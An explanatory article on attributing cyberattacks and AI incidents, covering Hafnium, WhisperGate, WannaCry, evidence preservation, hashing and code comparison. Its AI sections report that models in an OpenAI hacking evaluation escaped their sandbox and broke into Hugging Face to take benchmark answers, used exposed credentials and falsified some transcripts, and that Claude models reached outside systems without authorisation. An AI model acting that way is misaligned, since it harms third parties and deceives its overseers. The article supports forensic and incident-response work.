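# Attribution of Cyberattacks and AI-Caused Incidents: How Code and Actions Are Traced, and Why the Result Can Be Disputed

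## What it means to attribute an attack or an AI incident

Attribution in computer security means establishing who or what caused an incident, such as who broke into a network, who wrote a malicious program, or which AI system did harm and on whose behalf. The result is a reasoned judgment with a stated confidence, and it usually includes several findings. Investigators can know exactly which program did the damage without knowing who ran it, or be sure which country was involved but wrong about the person.

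The break-ins through Microsoft Exchange Server in early 2021 show that investigators can describe the tools and machines used in an attack without naming the people or agency behind it. On 2 March, Microsoft (2021) disclosed that intruders were getting into email accounts through four previously unknown flaws in Exchange, which many organisations use to handle their email. Once inside, the intruders installed web shells, small scripts through which an outsider can control a server remotely, and Microsoft published identifying fingerprints for eight of them. It also reported that the intruders worked mostly from virtual servers leased in the United States. Microsoft attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group it called Hafnium, which it assessed to be state-sponsored and operating out of China, but it named no person or agency.

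Attribution to an agency came four months later, in July 2021, when the White House statement *The United States, Joined by Allies and Partners, Attributes Malicious Cyber Activity* (2021) blamed hackers affiliated with China's Ministry of State Security, an intelligence service. Attribution to individuals took longer. A US indictment of November 2023 charged two Chinese nationals, Xu Zewei and Zhang Yu, but the Justice Department did not make it public until Italian police arrested Xu in Milan in 2025. According to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, Xu worked for a company called Shanghai Powerock Network and took his orders from officers of the ministry's Shanghai bureau. These were still allegations when he first appeared in court in Houston in April 2026.

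### The traces investigators work from

Programmers write source code, which people can read and edit. A compiler turns it into a compiled program, a file of processor instructions that people can read only with great effort. (Scripts such as web shells are not compiled.) Victims of an intrusion usually find only the compiled program, so anyone who later builds on the source code either wrote it or got it from someone who had it. According to Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan's *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2014), the security firm Symantec concluded in 2011 that the makers of Duqu, an espionage program, had access to the source code of Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges.

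A file hash is a short string of characters that a fixed formula computes from a file's contents. The same file always gives the same hash, and different files almost never share one, so if the hash of a file on a server matches a published hash, the defender has almost certainly found the same file. Changing even one character gives a different hash, so the comparison misses altered copies.

An internet address is the number by which other machines reach a device or a network. It leads investigators to a machine, which often belongs to a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing capacity in its data centres. The American location of Hafnium's servers therefore did not show where its members were. But renting can leave evidence about the attacker. Rid and Buchanan point out that the provider may hold registration details and server logs, which record events such as logins and requests,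 with their times. Analysts call technical traces of an intrusion, such as hashes and internet addresses, indicators of compromise.

A sandbox is a closed-off environment for running untrusted software so that it cannot reach anything else. Malware analysts use sandboxes to observe what a program does, and AI developers use them to test what a model can do.

### From the code to the state

A full attribution covers five levels: the code, the infrastructure, the activity cluster, the operator, and the organisation or state that directed the operator. Evidence at one level is seldom enough to establish the next.

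Investigators can more readily determine from code what happened than who did it, because different groups can use the same tools. Within three days of its first disclosure, Microsoft was reporting attacks on Exchange by several groups besides Hafnium. The antivirus firm ESET counted ten groups targeting the same flaws, as the security company DomainTools notes in *Examining Exchange Exploitation and its Lessons for Defenders*. The prosecutors in Xu's case rely on the web shells rather than the flaws, alleging that he installed web shells that were specific to Hafnium at the time.

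Infrastructure means the servers, addresses and domain names behind an attack. Attackers reuse these to save money and effort, which lets investigators link one intrusion to another. *Six Signals for Threat Attribution*, by the security specialist Lenny Zeltser, cites the US indictment of twelve Russian military intelligence officers for hacking the Democratic National Committee. One pool of cryptocurrency had paid for the servers and related domains, and the same hosting was used for both the break-in and the online personas that distributed the stolen files.

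Once enough evidence links a set of incidents, analysts group them into an activity cluster before naming anyone responsible. "Hafnium" is the label for one such cluster, and it denotes a pattern of behaviour. In *China's Covert Capabilities*, SentinelLABS, part of the security firm SentinelOne, counted four alleged hackers and at least three companies behind Hafnium. One of the companies, Shanghai Firetech, had sought patents on tools that nobody had publicly connected with Hafnium, including software for collecting data from Apple computers. SentinelLABS thinks the company is very likely behind other campaigns that analysts track under other names. So one cluster can cover several organisations, whose work may also appear in other clusters.

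The operator is the person or organisation that ran the code, and somebody else may have given the orders. Confidence does not always fall steadily from the code up to the state. With WhisperGate, destructive malware that hit Ukrainian government bodies on 13 January 2022, a month before Russia's full-scale invasion, the state was easier to identify than the unit or the individuals. *The Attribution Story of WhisperGate* (Adamov and Carlsson, 2025) describes how analysts came to agree that Russian military intelligence, the GRU, was behind the attack, but disagreed about which part of the GRU. ESET favoured Sandworm, Unit 74455, while a US indictment in September 2024 charged members of Unit 29155. Adamov and Carlsson then gave the attack's indicators and techniques to eight statistical classifiers trained on ten known groups, and five of the eight ranked Sandworm highest. The individuals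 were harder still to identify. The indictment also charged a young Russian civilian, and in 2025 the news outlet The Insider reported that his father had been responsible.

### The levels of an AI incident

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, that takes many steps toward a goal. When an agent does harm, the levels of attribution are the model, the account or test run in which it acted, the operator who ran it, and the party legally responsible. The activity cluster used to attribute cyberattacks has no close counterpart here. Thousands of unrelated customers may use the same model, so finding it in two incidents is weak evidence that they are connected.

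In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion. It knew that an autonomous AI agent had carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, but not which model powered the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The company had no suspect when it went to the police, The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

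Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI (2026) supplied the missing levels. OpenAI was the operator, and the models were its own GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased prototype. The test run was an internal evaluation on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking ability, for which OpenAI had reduced the models' usual refusals. By its account, the models exploited an unknown flaw in software that the sandbox used to install packages, worked their way to a machine with internet access, and broke into Hugging Face to get the benchmark's solutions. These are OpenAI's findings about itself, and by the end of July it had engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the models did.

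Legal responsibility remained unresolved. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw no malicious intent by OpenAI, and The Record could not find out whether his company would withdraw its complaint.

OpenAI was both developer and operator, so the chain of attribution was short. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described a longer one, in which Claude models reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a third party's test environment and then gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the environment online. Identifying the models alone would not have revealed the testing arrangement that gave them internet access.

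Investigators often do not identify which AI model was used in an attack. As of 17 November 2026, the public database *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) listed 289 reported attacks with stated or suspected AI use and named the model in 119 of them. It grades the evidence of AI use as confirmed in 146 cases, strong in 110 and suspected in 33. It includes only published reports, so attacks that nobody noticed or wrote up are missing.

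### Attribution as a matter of degree

Rid and Buchanan, both then at King's College London, argue that attribution gradually reduces uncertainty, whereas discussion of cyberattacks had long treated it as a problem that investigators either solve or fail to solve. Their Q Model sorts the work into three layers of questions. Tactical questions concern how the attackers got in, what code they ran, and which servers they used. Operational questions concern what kind of attack it was and what kind of attacker could have mounted it. To answer them, analysts combine the technical findings with other intelligence into competing hypotheses. Strategic questions concern who is responsible and why they did it. An inquiry can begin at any layer, and findings in each layer can correct the others, so Rid and Buchanan did not draw the model as a flowchart or a checklist.

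In their account, attribution improves mostly with a wider "aperture", the range of sources investigators can draw on. In 1998 US officials discovered a long series of intrusions into the Defense Department, NASA and other bodies, later known as Moonlight Maze. Investigators started from the digital traces, then added intercepted communications, human sources and even old overhead images of suspect buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. Together, these sources let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty. Identifying a single person can also link an intrusion to an organization. In 2014 a CrowdStrike researcher traced the online handle "cpyy" to a man named Chen Ping, then used details in Chen's photographs to place him at the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese military unit.

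Rid and Buchanan write that "attribution is what states make of it". Governments decide how much to spend on an inquiry and when the answer is good enough to act on, and both decisions depend largely on the damage done. An intrusion with no visible damage may get no inquiry at all.

The article has held up well, with some qualifications. It predicts that uncertainty will grow as analysis moves from technical to political questions, but the WhisperGate case partly reversed that pattern. The article partly allows for this by noting that the geopolitical setting can point to a culprit before the forensic work does. Almost all of its examples come from reports that security companies chose to publish, which probably favours successful inquiries. This may partly explain its confident claim that attackers "reliably make mistakes". The article also holds that only states can gather broad enough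 evidence to attribute the most sophisticated operations, but in the Hugging Face case the AI developer had the records that mattered.

### Technical, political and legal attribution

An analyst makes a technical attribution by concluding from traces that a certain group carried out an attack. A government makes a political attribution when it publicly blames another state, and it weighs alliances and likely reactions along with the evidence. A legal attribution is a conclusion under law that conduct counts as the act of a particular state. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (2025), by the Sino-European Expert Working Group, a group of European and Chinese legal scholars, holds that only legal attribution, under the customary law of state responsibility, can establish that a state has committed an internationally wrongful act.

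In the Exchange case, Microsoft's disclosure was technical and the White House statement was political. The charges against Xu fall under criminal law, so a conviction would establish his guilt but would not by itself decide whether China is responsible under international law.

Political attribution can have large effects even when no court is involved. SentinelLABS describes the July 2021 announcement as the first joint condemnation of Chinese conduct in cyberspace by the United States, Britain and the European Union, and says it provoked a Chinese publicity campaign about American hacking that was still running years later. A statement about a whole campaign can also obscure who did which part of it. SentinelLABS thinks people often wrongly blame Hafnium for the worst of the episode, the mass exploitation that began on 28 February 2021, which it attributes largely to other groups, some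 tied to the Chinese state and some criminal.

### What an attribution is for

The proof an attribution needs depends on its intended use, and above all on how much harm a mistake would cause and to whom.

Defenders need the least detailed attribution. They can block an address or search for a hash without knowing who the culprit is, and a false alarm wastes some of their working hours. Even attackers may respond to a report that names nobody. The security firm Kaspersky exposed the Miniduke and Icefog operations in 2013 without identifying a suspect or a country, and Rid and Buchanan note that the intruders still withdrew.

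A government must name the people or organizations whose assets it freezes through sanctions, but it does not need to try them first. The US Treasury sanctioned Yin Kecheng, one of the alleged hackers in the Hafnium cluster, in January 2025 after an intrusion into its own systems. The Justice Department did not release its charges against him until March, although one of the two indictments dated from 2017. Officials can also base sanctions on intelligence they would not show to a jury.

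Prosecution requires the strongest evidence, because prosecutors must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that a particular defendant committed particular acts. Strong evidence against a cluster or a state does not establish who was at the keyboard. SentinelLABS suspects that the charges against Xu and Zhang leave out other campaigns by the same companies partly because the evidence for those campaigns did not meet the legal threshold.

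Liability is about who must pay for harm. Civil courts in many countries require only that a claim be more likely true than not, a lower standard than in criminal cases. But a claimant in an AI incident may have to show who ran the model, who controlled its environment, and who failed to take reasonable care, as well as which model acted. Intent may matter little, though it matters a great deal when prosecuting a hacker.

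Repairing an AI system calls for a different kind of precision, because the engineers already know whose model it is and need to know which of several conditions produced the behaviour. In the Hugging Face case, the candidates included the flaw in the package software, the switched-off safeguards and the models' single-minded pursuit of a test score. OpenAI acted on all of them before its review was complete. It reported the flaw to the vendor, tightened its infrastructure even though this slowed its research, cut off its own researchers' access to the prototype, and promised stronger alignment and closer monitoring of internal tests. Acting on an unproven cause does little harm when the remedy is a tighter sandbox. But an engineer who blames the software flaw alone will patch it and leave the model as it was.

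## Preserving the evidence

Wiping and reinstalling the affected machines is the quickest way to clean up after an intrusion, but it also destroys most of the evidence for attribution. Defenders have to preserve evidence while they contain the damage, usually before they know whether they will accuse anyone.

### The order of work

Responders first disconnect affected machines from the network but leave them running, because switching a machine off erases its working memory. They suspend compromised accounts instead of deleting them, since deletion can remove an account's history. With an AI agent, isolating one machine may not be enough. In May 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on AI incidents. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants worried about agents that can reach many tools and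 connected services. Stopping such an agent may also mean revoking the passwords, keys and tokens that give it access.

Responders then collect evidence in the order in which it would disappear. They start with memory, because it holds the running programs, the open network connections and sometimes malware that is never written to disk. The capture tool uses some memory and so changes the machine slightly, which is why responders record which tool they ran and when. They then collect temporary files, disks, and finally backups and archived logs. In data centres, many companies automatically delete virtual machines when a job ends, so a whole machine may exist only briefly.

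An ordinary copy of a disk's files leaves out the space where deleted files may remain, so examiners copy the disk bit by bit. They connect the disk through a write blocker, a device that lets them read it but not alter it, and analyse the copy. They export logs in their original form, including those from firewalls and other separate equipment, and measure how far each machine's clock is from the correct time, because an error of three minutes can reverse the apparent order of two events.

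Responders compute a copy's hash as soon as they make the copy, and enter the hash in the custody record. This record, called the chain of custody, shows who held a piece of evidence at every point from its collection to its use in court. Each entry lists the item, its hash, the person, the date and time, and the reason for the transfer. A defendant can use a gap in the record to suggest that somebody swapped or edited the item. American judges often let the jury decide how much a gap matters.

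### What a hash can prove

Hashes also let examiners check whether a file has changed. The common SHA-256 function turns any file into a 256-bit number, usually written as 64 characters. There are about 10^77 possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash. With the older MD5 function, researchers can construct different files that share a hash.

Suppose an examiner copies a server's disk on 3 March and records the SHA-256 hash of the copy. In November an expert for the defence computes the hash again. If the two hashes match, the copy has not changed by a single bit since 3 March. If they differ, something has changed, but the hashes don't show what or why. A failing storage device could be the cause.

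The match does not show whether the server's log was altered on 2 March. If an intruder edited the log that day before the examiner copied and hashed it, the November check will still succeed. Anyone who can alter both the file and the recorded hash can also make them match again, so the examiner should keep the hash somewhere the file's custodian cannot change it.

Logs raise a further difficulty because they keep growing, and a hash of the whole log would change with each new entry. Software can chain the entries instead:

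h(n) = H( e(n) ‖ h(n−1) )

Here e(n) is the nth entry, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two pieces of data. Each hash depends on the one before it, so an edit to entry 500 changes the hash of that entry and every later one. SafeClaw's *Building Tamper-Proof Logs for AI Agents*, a page for a logging product, points out that an attacker could still recompute every hash from the edited entry to the end. Anyone who has independently recorded the latest hash can detect this, because the recomputed hash won't match. They can also detect the deletion of the last entries, which would otherwise go unnoticed because a shortened chain is still consistent with itself. Chaining cannot expose an entry that was false when the software first wrote it.

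### Logs that last long enough

An intact log can still be useless. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) released a logging guide for federal civilian agencies. According to Help Net Security's *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government* (2026), CISA warns that log data may arrive late, lack key details, carry unreliable timestamps or survive only as summaries. Many organisations feed all their logs into one analysis platform, and CISA advises against letting the platform's processed version become the only lasting copy. It also classes the output of AI analysis tools as derived data, so an AI-written summary of a log cannot replace the log.

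CISA distinguishes between data that analysts must be able to search immediately, data that can sit in cheaper storage, and evidence that needs immutable storage, where nobody can edit it. The federal baseline is six months of searchable logs and a year of retrievable ones. Recent AI incidents suggest that shorter periods would be risky. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by an executive of the security company Mitiga, reports that a false tip an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days, that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach there, and that Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

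A company that uses somebody else's model may have much less time. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a security blog post, gives 30 days as OpenAI's published default for keeping data from its API, the interface customers' software uses to reach its models. OpenAI keeps no copy for customers with zero-retention terms. After 72 days, a customer relying on the default would have nothing left to request.

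### What an AI incident adds

An AI agent's behaviour depends on its model, its instructions and whatever it has read so far. Copying a disk may capture none of these, so investigators also need several other records.

| Record | What it helps to establish | How investigators can lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which model acted, since versions behave differently | The developer updates or retires the model |
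| System prompt (the operator's standing instructions) | What the operator told the agent to do or avoid | The operator edits it and keeps no old copy |
| Transcript | What the agent read, and the reasoning and actions that followed | The retention period runs out |
| Tool calls, including rejected ones | What the agent did or tried to do | The software logs only successful calls |
| Account records | Which customer or test run the agent belonged to | The developer deletes them on schedule |
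| Credentials (their identifiers, not the secrets) | Whose authority the agent used | Several agents share one credential |
| Configuration | Which tools, network access, safeguards and randomness settings applied | The next run overwrites it |

Darinor recommends capturing these in the harness, the software that assembles the model's input and carries out its tool calls, because everything passes through it. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a score for how well a given decision can be reconstructed from the captured evidence, covering eight classes of property. Two safety tests can have the same success rate even though one leaves far less evidence of what happened.

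Tampering with the model itself is harder to document. The Legal 500's *When The Model Becomes The Crime Scene* (2026), an article for lawyers, notes that a compromised model leaves no clear log entry. The changes in its answers are hard to distinguish from ordinary drift, and an attacker may have poisoned its training data months earlier. Investigators therefore need saved copies of the model from before and after the suspected change. Customers usually cannot make these copies, and the article warns that their contract with the AI vendor may not mention cooperation with an investigation.

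Even a complete transcript may be partly false. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report by a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the July 2026 OpenAI incident. Hashing those transcripts afterwards would have preserved the false passages along with the true ones. Logs written by the systems that received the agents' commands, and kept out of the agents' reach, would have given investigators a second account of each action. They could have compared the two accounts to find false entries, learn what really happened, and check the transcripts that looked clean. The transcripts would still have mattered, because logs of actions do not contain the agents' reasoning.

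An independent log often identifies only the credential that was used. If twenty agents share one key, a database log may show that somebody used the key to read a file at 14:02, but any of the twenty could have done it. Comparing the log's times with the agents' transcripts may narrow the list, but only if the clocks agree and few agents were active at that moment. An agent working under an employee's login can leave the same trace as the employee. The Mitiga executive therefore advises giving each agent its own short-lived credential with limited permissions. This helps only if agents use the credentials they are given. OpenAI found that its agents had used credentials that third parties had left publicly exposed, and a log entry for one of those would point to the credential's owner.

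Investigators cannot reliably fill such gaps by running the model again. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, and the software usually picks each piece at random according to probabilities that the model computes. Each pick then becomes part of the input for the next. If an agent would repeat each of 200 decisions 99% of the time, it would repeat the whole sequence only about 13% of the time (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). Always choosing the most probable piece does not fully solve this, because processors round numbers slightly differently depending on how a server groups its requests, and a tiny difference can change which piece ranks first when two are almost equally probable. The agent's environment has usually changed too, including the websites it read and the other agents it interacted with.

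A rerun that shows the same behaviour demonstrates that the model is capable of it, but doesn't prove that it happened in the original run. A rerun without the behaviour is only weak evidence that it didn't happen. Even if 100 independent reruns never produce it, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Much lower rates still matter when many agents are running. METR writes that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, so a behaviour shown by one agent in a thousand would have occurred dozens of times.

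### The October 2026 practices

On 16 October 2026 NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published voluntary guidance for incidents in which AI agents act outside their instructions. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains. The ten practices fall into five stages:

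- Prepare: build technical controls (1) and get the organisation and its staff ready to respond (2).
- Detect: monitor for unexpected activity (3) and test and secure the monitors (4).
- Respond: collect, retain and analyse evidence (5) and shut down undesired activity (6).
- Recover: verify and strengthen containment before restarting agents (7).
- Report: coordinate with affected parties (8), notify the government (9) and inform the public (10).

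The guidance defines an "SI control incident" as one in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed, and a near-miss as an event that came close to this. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The agencies count an action as instructed if it results from a prompt injection (text planted in the agent's input to redirect it) or from a deliberately backdoored model. Deciding whether an event was a control incident therefore requires attributing the action. An investigator who has the agent's commands but not the web pages and messages it read cannot rule out a prompt injection.

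According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the fifth practice asks organisations to keep the material an investigation needs, including the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), checkpoints saved during training, the environments in which the agents ran, sandbox and network logs, and rejected actions and tool calls. Logs should be tamper-resistant, time-stamped, and detailed enough to reconstruct what the agents did and how they reasoned. Humans should verify the key facts, and models from outside the family under investigation should cross-check them. These checks matter because investigators may rely on AI for analysis. METR had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

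NIST, NSA and CISA recommend routing any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway, which can supply a log that the agents did not write. The agencies also recommend that organisations set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, so that a victim's evidence reaches somebody who can act on it.

Other measures can destroy evidence without planning. The first practice favours single-use infrastructure, but a machine's memory and local logs are lost when it is deleted after one run. The sixth practice calls for automatically shutting down the affected agents and rebuilding compromised environments. A company that follows both needs software that copies an environment before deleting it, and must decide in advance when stopping the harm is more urgent than capturing memory.

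Saved records also help with recovery. In the seventh practice National Law Review describes, an organisation might replay the recorded sequence of actions to check that its strengthened controls would have caught the incident. Replaying the record avoids the difficulty with rerunning a model, because the model does not have to choose the actions again.

The TechRadar contributor objects that the guidance leaves out the victims. He says that about half of the incidents four AI developers disclosed between July and October reached an outside party, and that none of the victims was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also criticises the guidance for recommending monitoring of the model, the harness, the host machine and the network but not identity systems, which issue and check credentials. His company has a commercial interest in security monitoring, but this criticism is sound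 for attribution, since identity system logs can connect an action on a victim's system to a particular agent.

Preserving evidence may also conflict with privacy rules. Transcripts can contain customers' personal data, which companies may have promised to delete or be legally required to keep to a minimum. National Law Review advises companies to plan before an incident how they will both protect privacy and preserve evidence, including procedures for a litigation hold, an order to stop routine deletion when a lawsuit is likely.

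## Comparing malicious code with known code

Once investigators have preserved a copy of a malicious program, they can compare it with malware that analysts have already studied. Security companies keep archives of millions of samples, many labelled with the group that used them. Shared code can link a new attack to an old one, but analysts still have to work out how both programs came to contain it.

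### From hashes to functions

Looking up a file's hash takes seconds but finds only exact copies. A fuzzy hash tolerates small changes. One common kind cuts a file into pieces at points that depend on the content, computes a very short hash of each piece and joins the results. Editing one passage of the file then changes only a few characters of the fuzzy hash, and software can score how similar two fuzzy hashes are. The method fails if the author recompiles the program with different settings or hides it with a packer, which is software that compresses or encrypts a program until it runs. It can also give two unrelated programs a high score because both contain the same large library.

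For a closer comparison, the analyst takes the program apart. They first remove any packing, often by running the program in a sandbox and copying the unpacked code from memory. A disassembler then turns the processor instructions into readable text and divides them into functions, blocks of code that each do one job, such as deleting a file. A decompiler then reconstructs approximate source code, usually without the names and comments the author wrote.

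Comparing two functions byte by byte rarely works, because their instructions contain memory addresses that shift when other parts of the program change. Matching tools therefore blank out the addresses before hashing a function, or compare its structure, meaning how many blocks of instructions it has and how jumps connect them. Comparing structure still works after more kinds of changes, but short functions often have the same structure by chance.

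Reused encryption keys can provide a stronger link than similar code. *Criminal Complaint*, by the FBI agent Nathan Shields (2018), describes a key used in the theft of $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016. The intruders installed a backdoor, a program that lets attackers return, using a command that contained a 24-character password. The hash of that password was the key that decrypted the malware. A foreign agency had found almost the same password, with the last 21 characters identical, in another North Korean intrusion. Nobody had published the password at the time of either attack, so coincidence is very hard to believe.

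### What the compiler leaves behind

A compiled program also contains traces of the computer it was built on. Compilers usually record the build time. Some programs include the path of a debugging file, which may contain a project name or the author's username. Menus and other text can have a language code. All of these depend on the settings of the author's machine, and anyone with the right software can edit them afterwards.

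Most Windows programs built with Microsoft's tools contain a further record, the Rich header. According to ESET's Poslušný and Kálnai (2020), in *Rich Headers*, Microsoft introduced it with an update to Visual Studio 97 and never documented it. The linker, the tool that joins separately compiled pieces into one program, writes the header. Each entry gives a tool's identifier, its exact build number, and how many of the program's pieces came from it. The linker computes a checksum from these entries and an older part of the file, uses it as a key to scramble the entries, and writes the word "Rich" and the key after them. Analysts find the word, read the key and unscramble the entries before it.

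The entries show the build environment and roughly how large the project is. Two files with identical headers probably come from the same project, or from the same packer. The counts change as a project grows, so analysts often compare only the tools and build numbers. ESET did this after an attack on a casino in Central America, which it linked to Lazarus, the industry's name for a group of North Korean hackers. A commercial protection tool had made the code of two files different, but both had the same list of tools and build numbers, which appeared in no clean file in ESET's collection. Their build times also matched to the second.

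A matching header is much weaker evidence when many people use the same tools. *Some Malicious PE Stats* (Mertens, 2026) examined 690,689 Windows programs from a public malware archive and found the most common compiler build in 19,603 of them. About 54% of the programs had a Rich header, compared with 73% of roughly a million malicious files in ESET's study. The gap is partly because Mertens included programs written for Microsoft's .NET platform, which generally have no Rich header, while ESET left them out.

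The header's checksum helps expose careless editing. It was wrong in 9% of the malicious files ESET examined and about 1% of the clean ones. A complete header copied from another program can still pass the check. The makers of Olympic Destroyer, malware used against the 2018 Winter Olympics, copied one from a Lazarus tool.

### Which matches count

Programmers usually use public libraries for jobs such as compression and encryption, and the linker often copies that code into the finished program. Programs by unrelated programmers can therefore share most of their code. Analysts first identify and set aside the library functions, then check how common each remaining match is.

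Suppose a sample has 500 functions. The analyst finds 420 of them in public libraries, 20 in other malware, and 60 nowhere else. Of the 20 found in other malware, several groups have used 8 and only one group has used the other 12. An unrelated program built on the same libraries could share the 420 library functions with the sample, so this 84% similarity is almost no evidence of who wrote it. The 8 functions used by several groups fit several suspects, so only the other 12, or 2.4% of the program, link the sample to a single group.

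Whether 12 shared functions are enough to link a sample to a group depends on what the functions are. Two programmers are unlikely to independently write the same long function that solves a problem in an unusual way. But if all 12 belong to a single component, anyone who obtained that component has all of them, so the analyst has only one link. The functions may also be unique to the group only within this archive. If a colleague later finds 7 of them in an obscure public project, only 5 remain as evidence for the link. The analyst should also check why the older samples have that group's label. If somebody assigned it because of these same functions, the match adds no independent evidence of who was responsible.

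Public code can become distinctive when somebody changes it. One Lazarus backdoor looked up an internet address and then released the memory this used in two ways, one needed only by very old versions of Windows. The security firm Mandiant told the FBI that many published code samples did the same, so this feature alone was weak evidence. But the backdoor also used a secret number to alter the address before connecting, which the published samples did not do. An FBI computer scientist searched the investigation's malware collection for the whole combination using a YARA rule, a description of patterns that software can look for in files. According to Shields, the search found four files, from three malware families already under investigation.

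### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware began spreading by itself between Windows computers, encrypting files and demanding payment in Bitcoin. It infected hundreds of thousands of machines in more than 150 countries and led the health service in England to cancel 6,912 appointments in a week.

Three days after the outbreak began, Google researcher Neel Mehta pointed out on Twitter that two malware samples shared code. Within hours, Kaspersky explained that one was an early WannaCry sample from February 2017 and the other was a Lazarus backdoor from February 2015. Analysts had already blamed Lazarus for the Bangladesh theft and the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures.

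The shared code imitated TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic. A computer opening a TLS connection sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, each with a two-byte code. To make its traffic look ordinary, the malware sent a list of 12, 18, 24, 30 or 36 codes picked at random from a table of 75. The codes come from a public standard, but the FBI found this table only in WannaCry and in malware with other links to Lazarus. Nineteen samples used it in the same way. Others, from the attacks on Sony and on two Asian banks, contained the table but no code that used it. Shields infers that one set of programmers was using a common library and had included the unused table by accident.

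The affidavit argues that an outsider is unlikely to have copied the code from an old Lazarus sample. Decompiling a program and compiling the result again produces noticeably different instructions, whereas the functions in these samples were nearly identical. This argument applies only to the functions, since the table alone would have been easy to copy.

The version that spread in May no longer contained the imitation TLS code, so investigators also had to show that the same people made the February, spring and May versions. The encryption and decryption components were nearly identical, and nobody had found published source code for the earlier versions. The ransom notes in the last two versions both listed "Messi" as the author. The first note had been edited for 156 minutes and the second for only four, which suggests that it was adapted from the first. Kaspersky called a false flag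 possible but improbable, noting that later versions had dropped the shared code. A planted clue would do little good in an early version that few people were likely to see.

Some of the compiler evidence was weaker. All three versions came from Visual C++ 6.0, a Microsoft tool from 1998 that Lazarus also used for most of its 32-bit malware. Shields concedes that this is not decisive. In Mertens' archive, 13% of the programs have the linker version number this tool writes, 6.0. The language files suggested a computer with Korean fonts and a clock nine hours ahead of universal time. In 2017 that was the time in South Korea but not in North Korea, which had moved its clocks back by half an hour in 2015.

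The US case relied on much more than code. The FBI used about 100 search warrants, covering some 1,000 email and social media accounts, and made about 85 formal requests to other countries. Symantec had found Lazarus tools on the network of a victim of the February version. Malware that spread the second version took its commands through a Saudi internet address. The hackers had previously used that address to create an email account for attacking banks in Bangladesh. In the weeks before the outbreak, someone using a North Korean internet address repeatedly visited a blog where a researcher had described work on the Windows flaw that WannaCry would exploit.

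The person charged was Park Jin Hyok, a programmer for Chosun Expo, which the affidavit calls a front company for the North Korean government. The evidence against him personally comes mainly from accounts in his own name, which had many connections to accounts that the hackers used under aliases. The shared code links the attacks to one group but does not show that Park wrote the code. The affidavit had to establish only probable cause, a far lower standard than a conviction requires.

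### What was disputed

Security companies disagreed at first about how much the shared code proved. DW's *As cyberattacks slow, potential N. Korea links* reported that Intezer Labs was convinced of the Lazarus link but did not explain its proof. A FireEye researcher thought the similarities "not unique enough", according to Fortune's *Researchers Think the WannaCry Ransomware Attack Is Similar to Those From North* (2017). Within weeks FireEye had concluded that the attackers at least shared development resources with suspected North Korean spies, The Cipher Brief reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Claims Further Lazarus Links but Critics Disagree* reported that James Scott of the Institute for Critical Infrastructure Technology, a think tank, still found the connection "premature and not wholly convincing" after Symantec published further links. He thought it more likely that WannaCry's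 developers had borrowed the code.

The government's early case was hard for outsiders to judge. When the press reported in June 2017 that the NSA also linked WannaCry to North Korea, Schneier (2017), in *NSA Links WannaCry to North Korea*, was sceptical but open to persuasion, and wanted more evidence than the agency was likely to release. The affidavit a year later addressed much of his doubt. North Korea responded that Park was a "non-existent" person, according to the BBC's *North Korea claims NHS and Sony hack suspect 'doesn't exist'*.

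Even if North Korean programmers wrote WannaCry, their government may not have ordered the attack. The ransomware contained a switch that let a researcher stop it and had no reliable way to tell which victims had paid. It earned about $140,000 and hit Russia and China hard. The Cipher Brief suggested that a less skilled North Korean team made it, that a skilled team lost control of it during testing, or that hackers were moonlighting. The code would look the same in each case. In 2021 the US Department of Justice alleged that Park and two other men belonged to units of North Korea's military intelligence agency, but moonlighting hackers could have belonged to those units too.

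### Other reasons for shared code

Shields acknowledges that any one similarity might mean only that somebody had shared or sold source code. Analysts need to consider several ways in which different operators can end up with the same code:

- **Purchase:** Several customers may run the same commercial product. Gamma International, for instance, sold its FinFisher surveillance software to law enforcement agencies.
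- **Theft:** Researchers found similarities between FinFisher and spyware sent to Bahraini activists. Gamma denied selling it to Bahrain's government and suggested that the regime had used a pirated copy, according to Scientific American's *CSI*.
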